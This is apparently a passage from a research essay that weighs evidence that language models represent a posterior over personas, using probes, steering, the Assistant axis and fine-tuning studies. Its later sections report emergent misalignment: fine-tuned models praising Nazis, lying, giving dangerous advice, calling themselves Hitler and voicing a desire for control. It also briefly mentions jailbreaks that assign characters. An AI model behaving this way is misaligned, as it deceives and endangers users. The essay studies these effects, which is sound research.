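The guarantee covers only the presence of the information, not whether it is stored linearly. Shai and colleagues cite a hand-built transformer that solves Random-Random-XOR perfectly but whose belief states cannot be read out linearly. So it is a real finding that trained networks do store belief states linearly. This finding helps anyone who wants to read beliefs out of a network, but it does not identify the characters that the beliefs are about.

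The two coins and their blends already illustrated the reason, which holds for any linear re-blending of characters. If a probe reads one set of weights as w = Wa + c, and another set of characters has weights Mw for some fixed matrix M, then

Mw = (MW)a + Mc

This is another linear probe on the same activations, and it fits perfectly if the original does. Riechers and colleagues also state that the belief geometry of a minimal model is unique only up to a linear transformation.

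A further assumption can narrow the choice. In long sequences, the weights of coins A and B approach 0 and 1, but the weights of Mostly-A and Mostly-B do not. A researcher who assumes that the true characters lie at the extreme points of the activations would therefore choose coins A and B.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched for such extreme points in the language model Gemma-2-9B. Levinson took 16,384 features of one layer from a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Levinson grouped these features and found 13 groups whose activity roughly filled a triangle or a tetrahedron. In five of them, position within the shape predicted next-token probabilities better than any single feature did, in at least one version of the test. None of the three randomly assembled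 comparison groups passed the test.

Levinson calls this evidence preliminary, and there were only three comparison groups. The corners of the five shapes corresponded to things like grammatical person, sentence complexity and the grammatical role of a word, and none corresponded to a persona. The shapes also couldn't be compared with an ideal posterior, because nobody knows the true hidden states behind ordinary text.

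A probe can also score well by memorising its training labels. If a model's activations contain 4,000 numbers and the researcher has 1,000 labelled texts, a linear probe can usually match any labels, even random ones. Testing on new texts reveals this, unless the same words identify the author in both the old and new texts. If "sorry" appears only in the polite author's texts, a probe can detect that word even if the network doesn't represent any author.

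A control task measures how much of a probe's accuracy could arise in this way. The researcher assigns each word to a persona at random, labels the texts accordingly and trains the same kind of probe. The network's training would not have taught it these labels, so accuracy on them reflects what the probe can memorise. We learn little about the network from a probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on the random ones. A control score of 55% would be much more encouraging. Shuffling the labels in the Mess3 experiment was a simpler check, because it removed any consistent link between text and label that a probe could memorise. Riechers and colleagues ran another useful check by probing networks with random parameters, which gave a poor fit.

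### Behaving like a posterior

A variable found by a probe would be better evidence of a persona posterior if it also behaved like one in ways that the fitting did not impose:

- It responds to unlike cues for the same persona.
- Each cue changes its log-odds by the amount of evidence the cue carries.
- It does not drift on average while the model writes its own text.
- Once its value is known, the earlier text gives no further help in predicting behaviour that depends on the persona.

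The boat example tests the first property. The persona experiment in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* tracked a variable inside a pretrained model, but all its evidence was first-person statements, so it does not show whether spelling or choice of topic would have changed the same weights.

A probe can fail on new cues even when the model represents the variable, because the activations may lie along a curve. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B, a small pretrained model, long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. As the distribution's mean changed, the activations traced out a curve. A set of probes identified which of nine means had produced a list with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 became less accurate on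 pairs farther along the curve. A single linear probe for a persona might likewise work only on texts similar to its training data.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, carried out a test close to the second property on personas in a large model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 128 questions about whether it would make a certain statement, each with the answer that a narcissist, for example, would give. They then measured the probability that the model answered a new question in character. Leaving aside a term for steering, their formula for the log-odds is

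b + γN^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples, b is the starting level, and γ and α describe how fast the evidence accumulates. Including the steering term, predictions from the formula had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities in conditions held out from the fitting.

If the examples were independent evidence given the persona, the log-odds would grow in proportion to N, but they grew more slowly. If they grew with the square root of N, for example, 64 examples would count only eight times as much as one. Slower growth is still consistent with Bayesian updating, since a Bayesian reader who thought the answers repetitive would also discount them. The researchers did not test whether an especially revealing statement counted for more than a vague one. They also inferred the belief from the model's answers rather than from a probe, so the result is only indirect evidence about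 an internal variable.

Their account also assumes that log-odds change linearly along a direction in the activations, whereas the probes for Mess3 read out probabilities linearly. Log-odds are roughly linear in probability near 0.5, but not near 0 or 1. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 adds as much log-odds as going from 0.5 to 0.91, yet it barely changes the probability. A probe that fits texts where the persona is moderately uncertain may therefore be inaccurate on texts where it is nearly certain.

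The choice of scale matters even more when testing for drift, because a persona's probability must stay constant on average while the model writes, but its log-odds need not. In the collection of polite and rude texts, the rude author's probability starts at 0.20 and still averages 0.20 after one sentence, while the log-odds fall by 0.22 on average. If a probe reads log-odds, researchers need to convert the readings into probabilities first, or a perfect posterior will appear to drift.

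Falck et al. and Kim et al. tested for drift in large models' output probabilities, not in an internal persona variable. Sarfati et al. and Bigelow et al. supplied the evidence themselves rather than having the model generate it, so their main results do not show how the internal state changes as a model reads its own writing.

To test the last property, a researcher can compare different texts that lead to the same posterior. After one rude sentence and five polite ones, the rude author has a probability of 0.18, close to the 0.20 before any text. If only the posterior matters, the next sentence should be about as likely to be rude after those six sentences as it would be with no text before it. A model that also copies earlier rudeness would be ruder after the six sentences, even though the probe reading would be nearly the same.

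Ehrlich and colleagues came close to this test in their artificial setting. They replaced the part of the activations that encoded the belief about one agent with the same part from a different sequence. This moved the next prediction about 98% of the way to what the replacement belief implied, although the original text was still in the context. Such replacements worked poorly for some other processes. The researchers also measured only the next token, and a transformer could recover the original belief at a later position by rereading the text. The formula in Bigelow and colleagues' large-model experiments assumes that the text affects the answer only through the log-odds. The good fit gives this some support, but the prompts varied mainly in the number of examples, and the researchers did not set out to match the log-odds across very different texts.

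### How rude, or how probably rude

A variable that responds to many cues may still measure how strong a trait is rather than how probable it is that the speaker has it. Suppose one reader knows that the author is mildly rude and that 26% of the author's sentences are rude. Another reader thinks the author is equally likely to be the polite or the rude author from the first example. Both readers give the next sentence a 26% chance of being rude.

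If that sentence is rude, the first reader's estimate of further rudeness stays at 26%, because it had nothing to learn about the author. The second reader's probability for the rude author rises to 0.96, and its estimate of further rudeness rises to 48%. Before the sentence, an activation direction for rudeness, such as a persona vector, might have the same value in both readers. It would then be tracking expected rudeness, not the probability of a persona.

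In their formula, Bigelow and colleagues treat the probability of an in-character answer as the probability of the persona. But a model that gives narcissistic answers 60% of the time could be assigning 60% probability to the speaker being a thorough narcissist, or 100% to the speaker being a moderate one. The average answer to single questions would be the same in both cases. Several answers from the same speaker could distinguish them, as in the earlier test with ten incriminating questions, provided the model is not copying its previous answers.

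Sarfati and colleagues call the state they found a posterior, but their curves follow the average and spread of the numbers that the model predicts. When the average of the list jumped from 300 to 700 in one experiment, the model's predicted average followed quickly, while the spread of its predictions widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. A wider spread may reflect uncertainty about the new average or a higher estimate of how much the numbers themselves vary. For example, a known average and an expected spread of 140 give the same overall spread as an expected spread of 100 and an uncertainty of 98 about the average. A probe would need training examples in which the two kinds of uncertainty vary separately to show which of them the activations represent.

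## Changing the internal representation and measuring the effect

A probe can read a persona's probability perfectly from a part of the network that has no influence on the output. To find out whether the part a probe reads does influence the output, researchers change it and measure the effect on the text. If that part represents a posterior over personas, the output should change by a specific amount, and the persona's other traits should change with it.

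### Trading steering against examples

Suppose a persona has a prior probability of 0.05, and the prompt contains examples of how that persona answers questions. Each example is twice as likely under this persona as under the alternative. In log-odds, the prior is −2.94 and each example adds 0.69, so four examples bring the total to −0.17, which corresponds to a probability of 0.46.

Steering that lowers the log-odds by 2 brings the total to −2.17, a probability of 0.10. Removing about 2.9 examples (2/0.69) would have the same effect. If every example adds the same amount to the log-odds, this equivalence holds for a prompt of any length, although the change in probability varies a great deal.

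| Examples in the prompt | Persona's probability | After steering by −2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 12 | 0.995 | 0.967 | 0.03 |

Someone who tested the vector only with 12 examples might conclude that it has little effect. A control that subtracted a fixed amount of probability would give the same drop in every row, so these figures would rule it out.

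### A posterior or a dial

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) shows that, in a simplified model, steering multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales. If a question has two possible answers, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds between them, whether or not the network represents a persona. Steering that only makes answers showing the trait more likely could therefore produce every number in the table.

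The two explanations predict different results when a persona shows a trait only some of the time, or has more than one trait. In the earlier examples, half of the rude author's sentences are rude and 30% mention boats. For the polite author, the figures are 2% and 3%. The next table compares steering that raises the log-odds of the rude author with a dial that raises the log-odds of a rude sentence.

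| Added log-odds | Rude sentences, posterior | Boats, posterior | Rude sentences, dial | Boats, dial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 8% | 12% | 8% |
| 2 | 33% | 21% | 49% | 8% |
| 4 | 47% | 28% | 88% | 8% |
| 6 | 50% | 30% | 98% | 8% |

The rude author is rude only half the time, so no change to the posterior can make more than half the sentences rude. If rudeness increases, mentions of boats must also increase, by an amount that follows from the two authors' habits. If steering produced 88% rude sentences, or increased rudeness without increasing mentions of boats, it would have done something other than shift the odds between these two authors.

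### Steering a model towards narcissism

Bigelow and colleagues tested the trade-off between steering and examples on five personas: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each persona had 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The in-character answer was "Yes" for half of them and "No" for the other half, so a vector that only favoured the word "Yes" would have had no effect on average.

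For each persona, the researchers took the model's average activation on questions followed by the in-character answer and subtracted the average for the opposite answer. They added multiples of this difference at whichever layer gave the strongest effect, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their full formula for the persona's log-odds is

am + b + γN^(1−α)

where m is the multiple of the vector and a is the effect of one unit of it. The other terms, already described, give the starting level and the evidence from N examples.

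They fitted the four constants separately for each persona and model, using average answers at 25 prompt lengths and 29 steering strengths. To test the fit, they left out about three neighbouring strengths at a time and predicted the results at those strengths. The correlation was 0.98 for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, and 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B. For traits the models already tended to show, such as an interest in science, it was 0.87.

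These correlations are less impressive than they look, because many of the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, and any curve that rises in about the right place will fit those well. The formula also predicts how many examples it takes to make the in-character answer the more likely one. This number is harder to predict, and the correlations for it were 0.97 for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma and 0.91 for Qwen. The researchers refitted the constants each time, so none of these tests involved predicting results for a new persona.

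The number of examples that a given amount of steering cancels depends on how many there are, because the evidence grows more slowly than the number of examples. If it grows with the square root of N and four examples still bring the persona to 0.46, steering by −2 cancels 3.7 examples out of four, but 21 out of 64. The same steering always cancels the same amount of evidence, measured in log-odds, but the researchers inferred that evidence from the same answers they were trying to explain. A stronger test would separately measure how much each example favours the persona, for instance by having the model answer in each character, and then use those measurements to predict the effect of steering.

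The formula works only over a limited range of steering strengths, about −3 to 3 for the three "dark" personas and −1.5 to 1.5 for the two nihilistic ones. Beyond that range, the probability of an in-character answer moves towards 0.5, even when the prompt contains a long list of examples, whereas a posterior pushed further in one direction would keep approaching 0 or 1. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that strong steering takes the activations outside the region where they represent beliefs linearly. Sarfati and colleagues, who found that beliefs about numbers lie along curves, conclude that an intervention has to follow the shape of the representation. Steering had no clear effect on another model, phi-4-mini-instruct.

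Bigelow and colleagues interpret steering as a change to the persona's prior. But Bayes' rule adds the prior and the evidence in log-odds, so the results would fit equally well if steering acted like a few extra examples. The results also fit a dial, because the formula's ceiling is 100% and the questions for each persona measure only how often the model gives the in-character answer. The experiment is good evidence that steering and examples add in log-odds, but it does not test either of the predictions that would distinguish a posterior from a dial.

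### Whether later evidence undoes the change

If a network stores a posterior and updates it, a single change to that posterior should persist. New evidence would add to the altered value, so the steered and unsteered runs would stay the same distance apart in log-odds. The experiments on narcissism and the other personas could not test this because the steering vector was applied the whole time the model read the prompt, which produces a constant gap even if the network stores nothing.

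In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of coin tosses and made a single change to the activations at its last few tokens, using the average activation difference between records with 75% and 25% heads. This shifted the prediction for the next toss as intended. They then added 16 new tosses and measured how much of the effect remained.

An ideal observer who has seen 16 tosses keeps 53% of the original effect after 16 more. With an unaltered record, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B kept 42% and 43%, respectively. When the effect came from steering, they kept at most 12% and 24% of it. A passage about a town library, as long as the new tosses, left the steered prediction in place, so the new evidence undid the change rather than the added text alone.

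Qwen3.8-27B behaved differently. When the researchers changed 16 positions, it kept 40% of the effect, compared with 29% for an ordinary record. Three-quarters of its layers carry a running state forward instead of using attention, which is how a transformer uses information from earlier tokens. This might explain the difference, but Qwen3.8-27B was the only model with this design in the steering test, and it also belongs to a newer generation.

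Li and colleagues propose that the models reread the text to work out how much evidence supports an answer, rather than keeping a count. On that account, the steered activations in the two smaller models supply an answer with no text to support it. They also tried to steer the amount of evidence, by adding the difference between records of 64 and 8 tosses to the shorter record. In Llama-3.1-8B, the altered record still counted for only 3 to 5 tosses against new evidence, while the long record counted for 17. Coin tosses are very different from characters, but the model is closely related to the one that Bigelow and colleagues steered, so a persona installed by steering may not respond to new evidence as one established by the text does.

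Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) give an example of a successful intervention in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*. They trained language models with 7 billion parameters to write down the current state of a simple system after each move. They then altered the internal representation of one written state without changing the visible text. In the two versions of the task, the main model applied the next move to the altered state 80% and 91% of the time. Random changes of the same kind had this effect only about 2% of the time. When the researchers changed the next move, the result changed accordingly, so the intervention had supplied a state for the model to compute from and not just an answer.

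Shih and colleagues did not find the same thing with a standard steering method. In one test it made a Qwen model put present-tense verbs into the past tense, and in another it made a Llama model translate English into Spanish. The successful vectors were 77 and 26 times as large as the typical difference between the activations of a model doing the task and one not doing it. Vectors the size of that difference had little effect. The researchers chose these two settings because steering worked well in them, so the figures may not be typical. The figures are still a reason to report the size of a persona vector alongside the natural difference between two personas. A vector 50 times as large as that difference may produce the right character without recreating the state in which the model normally plays it.

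### Persona vectors

Chen and co-authors (2025) introduced persona vectors, directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) outlines the automated procedure, which starts from a description of the trait, collects activations from two contrasting groups of responses and subtracts one average from the other. Adding the resulting vector to the model's activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it suppresses the trait.

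According to Marks and colleagues, these vectors cause the corresponding behaviour, and training data, system prompts and examples in the prompt can all raise or lower the activity along them. They take this as a sign that training works like conditioning, because training and evidence in a prompt change the same internal variable. This supports the existence of some shared variable, but a variable that tracks how evil the text is likely to be would also change with all three.

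The "evil" vector can be broken down into more specific features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. A villain might well combine these traits, so the vector seems to represent more than a single behaviour. But a single direction can only strengthen or weaken all the traits together, so it cannot represent a belief that links them in any other way.

The spread of scores could help to separate the two readings. Researchers often grade steered text on a scale. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, a judge scores each continuation from 0 to 100 for evil. Suppose the average score under moderate steering is 50. If steering has changed the odds between a saint and a villain, about half the texts should score near 100 and half near 0, and stronger steering should move texts from the low group to the high one. If steering has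 strengthened a trait, most texts should score near 50, and their scores should rise together as steering gets stronger. But a mixture of many characters with different degrees of evil would also produce a smooth spread, so this test again needs a list of characters.

The side effects of steering are also informative, but only if researchers predict their size. In *Stories in Space* (2026), steering a model towards sadness also changed how it judged anger. This could happen because the model has a posterior over characters, and sad characters in stories are often angry too. It could also happen because the model has separate dials for sadness and anger whose directions overlap. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher could measure how strongly sadness and anger are correlated in the model's unsteered text, and use that to calculate how much anger the added sadness should bring.

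### The Assistant axis

For *The Assistant Axis*, researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For every role, each model answered 240 questions under five instructions. A second model discarded replies that did not express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the rest to get a vector for each role.

Between 4 and 19 dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation among these vectors. The most important dimension was nearly the same in all three models. It ran from fantastical or theatrical characters to roles like consultant and reviewer, and the default Assistant was close to the consultant end. The Assistant axis is the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

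To measure the effect of steering, the researchers told the models to act as a lawyer, an economist or one of 48 other roles in which they normally still describe themselves as AI. Steering away from the Assistant made the models more likely to stop describing themselves this way. For example, Qwen, as an economist, claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Steering towards the Assistant made the models less likely to give harmful replies to prompts that assign them a harmful character. Without steering, these prompts produced harmful replies between 65% and 89% of the time.

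The researchers also tried a gentler intervention, which they call activation capping. It changes the activations only when their component along the axis falls below a threshold, and then raises that component to the threshold. Applying it to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering the overall score on four tests of ability.

These results show that the direction affects how the models present themselves, but it is less clear that a position on the axis represents the probability of the Assistant. Suppose a model gives the Assistant a weight of 0.90, a human professional 0.08 and a mystic 0.02. If steering lowers only the Assistant's weight, the professional must stay four times as likely as the mystic, however strong the steering. In Llama and Gemma, moderate steering produced human or software-like characters, while extreme steering produced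 a mystical, theatrical voice. The relative odds of the other characters therefore changed, which a lower weight for the Assistant does not explain by itself. Extreme steering may also have disrupted the models' normal processing, as it seems to have done in the narcissism experiments, so a more careful test would use only moderate steering.

The model's position along the axis also seems to depend less on accumulated evidence than it would if it reflected a posterior over a lasting character. In simulated conversations, the content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position. The researchers conclude that the latest message matters more than the model's previous position. However, a user's message partly reflects the earlier conversation, so these figures could include some effect of accumulated evidence. A mixture in which the character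 is often redrawn could also produce the same pattern.

The "angel" and "demon" roles lie about equally far from the Assistant, but the model gave more harmful answers after playing a demon than after playing an angel. Position on the axis therefore does not identify which character has replaced the Assistant. On current evidence, the axis is better described as a graded measure of how Assistant-like the model is, which may depend partly on the probability of the Assistant.

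### Matching any network to any algorithm

A mixture can fit any output because its remaining component can be whatever makes up the difference. An account of the network's internals can be made to fit in a similar way if researchers are free to decide which activations count as the persona's probability.

Causal abstraction formally defines what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. It requires a map between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables, such that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the activations mapped to it. To test a map, researchers run the network on two texts and copy the activations that supposedly hold a variable from one run into the other. They then check whether the network's output matches the algorithm's output after the same swap. The share of outputs that match is called the interchange-intervention accuracy.

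Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can take any form, any network can be matched to any algorithm under fairly mild assumptions. The main ones are that different inputs produce different activations and that suitable activations can produce any output. Roughly, this is because a sufficiently complicated map can infer the input text from the activations, calculate the posterior probability of the rude author itself and label the result as the network's persona variable. After someone changes that variable, running the map backwards gives activations that produce the required output. The match can therefore succeed even if only the map implements the algorithm.

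Sutter and colleagues showed that this also happens in practice. They used language models with random parameters and a task in which the model has to name the recipient in a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". An untrained model cannot do this, but a flexible map still reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. A successful intervention is therefore weak evidence unless we also know how complicated the map was.

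The usual reply is to restrict the map, most often to linear functions, before looking at the results, and the theorem then no longer applies. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of restriction as part of the question of what it takes for a system to carry out a computation, and notes that neuroscientists disagree about whether linear maps are too permissive or too strict. It adds that no pretrained large language model was then known to hold a causal variable in a non-linear form.

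*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even a linear map can mislead by linking unrelated features so that they behave like the variable a researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. More flexible linear maps made such false pathways more likely, but maps limited to rotations missed some real representations.

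A map should therefore also work on texts unlike those used to find it. Suppose researchers find a direction for the rude author using only insults, then keep that direction fixed. If changing the representation along it alters the mentions of boats by the predicted amount, the map cannot have been fitted to that result. As with probes, the same procedure should fail on a network with random parameters.

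The steering experiments on personas do quite well on the first standard. A difference between two averages is a single direction, and researchers don't fit it to the effect it is supposed to have, though they usually choose the layer and strength that work best. The experiments do less well on the second standard, because Bigelow and colleagues predicted the effects of new steering strengths on the same kind of question they had used to compute the vector.

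Even a perfect intervention may not determine which characters are the real ones. In the example of the two coins and their 80/20 blends, deleting Mostly-B multiplies the odds on coin A by four, whatever the earlier tosses were. Steering towards coin A by 1.39 in log-odds has exactly the same effect. An engineer who made this change and saw every later prediction shift as expected could correctly report either having removed Mostly-B or having quadrupled the odds on coin A.

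## What fine-tuning experiments show about persona selection

Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Unlike steering, it changes a network's parameters, so its effects last. If the persona view is right, fine-tuning should mostly change which character speaks rather than the characters themselves.

### Training examples as evidence

Marks and colleagues discuss a strict form of this idea, which they call "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, training on a reply makes the model give more weight to authors who were likely to write it and less to the others, much as Bayes' rule would.

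Suppose the Assistant starts out as a mixture of two personas, a careful programmer with weight 0.99 and a saboteur with weight 0.01. The saboteur leaves a security hole in half of his programs, and the careful programmer in 5% of hers. On unrelated questions, the saboteur gives harmful answers 60% of the time and the careful programmer never does. Each training example is a program with a security hole. In one version of the data nobody asked for the hole, while in the other a teacher requested it for a class, a request both personas comply with 90% of the time.

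| Training examples | Saboteur's weight, hole not requested | Harmful answers elsewhere | Saboteur's weight, hole requested | Harmful answers elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 5.5% | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 30% | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| 4 | 0.99 | 59% | 0.01 | 0.6% |

Both authors keep their own habits throughout, so the share of harmful answers can approach the saboteur's 60% but never exceed it. The same program has no effect when a teacher has asked for it, because both authors are then equally likely to write it. Results from a real model could contradict each of these predictions, as long as the list of authors is fixed beforehand.

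### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and co-authors fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in answers unrelated to programming (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026, *Conditional misalignment*). Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance.

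Betley and co-authors also trained models on two control datasets. One paired the same requests with secure code, and the other kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as teaching. Neither control produced broad misalignment in their tests. They suggested that the second was harmless because nobody needs to assume bad intentions to explain the replies. This result matches the third prediction from the example.

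The rates fit exact conditioning less well. If a malicious author were only 1% more likely than a well-meaning one to write each of the 6,000 programs, together the programs would multiply the odds of malice by more than 10²⁵. The model would then answer only as the malicious author. Either that author also gives the harmless 80% of answers, or training treats each example as much weaker evidence than Bayes' rule does. Marks and colleagues describe the process only as "similar to Bayesian updating", which doesn't specify how strongly each example counts.

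Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching dataset can also cause some misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 on it and added a sentence about preparing class materials to the test questions. Misaligned answers rose from almost none to 7.1%, while the rate stayed near zero for models trained on secure code. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%.

They found the same dependence on context when they diluted the bad data. In one experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were ordinary recipes without fish. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user was bored on a fishing trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. The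 rate was 25% when a system prompt (the developer's standing instruction to the model) asked for answers as Python strings.

A single weight on a malicious Assistant cannot describe these models, but a sequence-level mixture can if the mention of fish or Python is evidence about which kind of author from the training data is writing. A network that had only learned to link certain cues to certain behaviour would show the same pattern.

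### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, developers train a model on examples with an added instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to three datasets that cause emergent misalignment. When tested without the sentence, the resulting models gave far fewer misaligned answers but still wrote insecure code.

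The meaning of the instruction mattered, since one that mentioned subtle errors in the code worked, but a similarly worded one that said only that users often ask for code did not. The researchers also trained a small Qwen model to write in capitals as "Alice" and in Spanish as "Bob", then trained it on replies in capitalised Spanish. Telling the model during this second training that it was Bob reduced its later use of Spanish about as much as explicitly instructing it to speak Spanish. Telling it that it was Alice had a weaker effect on its use of capitals.

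On the persona view, when an instruction requests bad behaviour, the request explains that behaviour, so no bad character is needed to explain it. Tan and colleagues offer a mechanism that doesn't involve characters. An instruction that makes the training replies less surprising leaves less for training to change. In a choice between two replies, training pushes up the log-odds of the training reply with a strength equal to one minus its current probability. If an instruction raises that probability from 0.05 to 0.90, the push falls from 0.95 to 0.10.

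Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a consequence of this idea. They measured how strongly each instruction brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, and how well it worked as an inoculation. The two measures had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions made the Qwen 2 base model cheat on programming tests before training, but they still reduced the cheating it learned. The mechanism doesn't obviously explain this exception, although the instructions could have raised the probability of cheating by too little to show up in the samples.

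Inoculated models can also react to instructions in ways that have little to do with what those instructions imply about a speaker. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions answered as Adolf Hitler would have answered them, for example by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. The 90 questions all asked for an unusual answer format. When a question asked for that format after training, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

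The researchers then trained ten models with the added instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of them identified as Hitler at most 1% of the time. With it, nearly all the answers named Hitler, except in one model that the researchers excluded because the inoculation had failed. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also led the models to identify as Hitler at substantial rates. If the models were responding to what the instruction implied about the speaker, the opposite instruction should have made Hitler less likely, so shared wording seems a better explanation.

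### The toxic persona feature

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the internal change behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, the tool Levinson used on Gemma, on part of GPT-4o's pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They compared the original model's activations on 44 test questions with those of nine misaligned versions, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of the answers incoherent.

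They named the strongest one the "toxic persona" feature. In a public collection of pretraining text, it was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. It was also active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), especially those that assign the model a character. Adding the feature to the original GPT-4o produced answers in the style of a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed their misaligned answers. The change in its activity separated all the misaligned models in the comparison from all the aligned ones. In models trained on a mix of good and bad examples, it became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, a level at which the tests detected no misaligned answers.

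The researchers chose the ten features for their effect on misalignment, so the effect is partly a result of the selection. The texts that activate the features are more informative because the researchers didn't use them to make the selection. Several of the other nine features respond to sarcastic characters, and some respond to something closer to a genre or tone, such as scathing reviews or understated narration. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results in four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search through a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination.

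These findings suggest that fine-tuning uses something the network learned from stories and quotations. They don't show that the feature represents a probability, because, as with the steering experiments in the previous section, a feature that just controls the level of toxic speech could have the same effects.

Reversing the misalignment took very little training. Wang and colleagues took a model trained on 6,000 insecure programs and fine-tuned it on about 120 secure ones, which lowered its misalignment rate to 0.1%. Fine-tuning on good health advice instead lowered the rate to 0.5%. A brief correction could plausibly work if the old Assistant was still available. But under Bayes' rule the order of the evidence doesn't matter, so each secure program would need to count about 50 times as much as an insecure one just to cancel the earlier training. Fine-tuning evidently gives recent examples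 more influence than conditioning would.

### How training could spread without characters

Broad misalignment might not require a distribution over characters. Suppose a network has one direction in its activations that makes replies more harmful on every subject. Training on bad medical advice can strengthen that direction, or it can teach the network a more complicated rule that applies only to medicine. If all the training questions are medical, nothing in the data penalises the broader change.

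A small calculation shows how far such a change might spread. Let u be a shift towards harmful answers on every subject and m a further shift for medical questions only. Training on medical questions requires u + m = 2. If both shifts start at zero, gradient descent, the usual training method, finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares, u = m = 1. Half of the total shift on medical questions then appears on every other subject. With four training subjects, each with its own extra shift, u rises to 1.6. In this model, broader training data produce broader misalignment even though no step involves a speaker.

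Some experiments support this explanation. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, cite studies that found similar linear representations of misalignment across models, and others suggesting that broad misalignment is easier to learn than misbehaviour confined to one subject. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried different training schedules for the same narrow task. None of their strong runs was better aligned on other subjects at a similar or lower training loss. Fine-tuning also shifted activations in similar directions for the training questions and the unrelated test questions.

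Inoculation also fits this explanation, because an instruction that raises the probability of the bad replies reduces the pressure to strengthen the harmful direction. The results on the toxic persona feature also fit if the feature is that direction and villains' speech is simply the part of the pretraining text with the most harmful language.

### Experiments that could separate the two

The two explanations make different predictions about harmless training data. Naming Wagner as a favourite composer is not harmful, so a shared direction for harm doesn't explain why training on 90 such answers should make a model call itself Hitler, whereas adopting the persona of someone who fits all 90 does. Dubiński and colleagues report that the trained models also gave misaligned answers 11% of the time. Marks and colleagues give a similar example, in which a model trained to use archaic names for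 birds said that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. Tan and colleagues produced emergent misalignment by training models on unpopular tastes in art, music and literature, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos.

A single harmful direction does not adequately explain these results. A network could still have many directions, including one for Hitler and one for the nineteenth century, and training could strengthen whichever ones fit the data. That would be close to persona selection in practice, although the strengths of the directions would not have to behave like probabilities.

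Wang and colleagues also found more than one kind of misalignment. Models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice were more likely to give harmful advice. Steering with the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, whereas steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire increased factual errors. No trained model's pattern of misbehaviour matched the effect of any single feature. Either a combination of characters or a combination of separate traits could produce these patterns.

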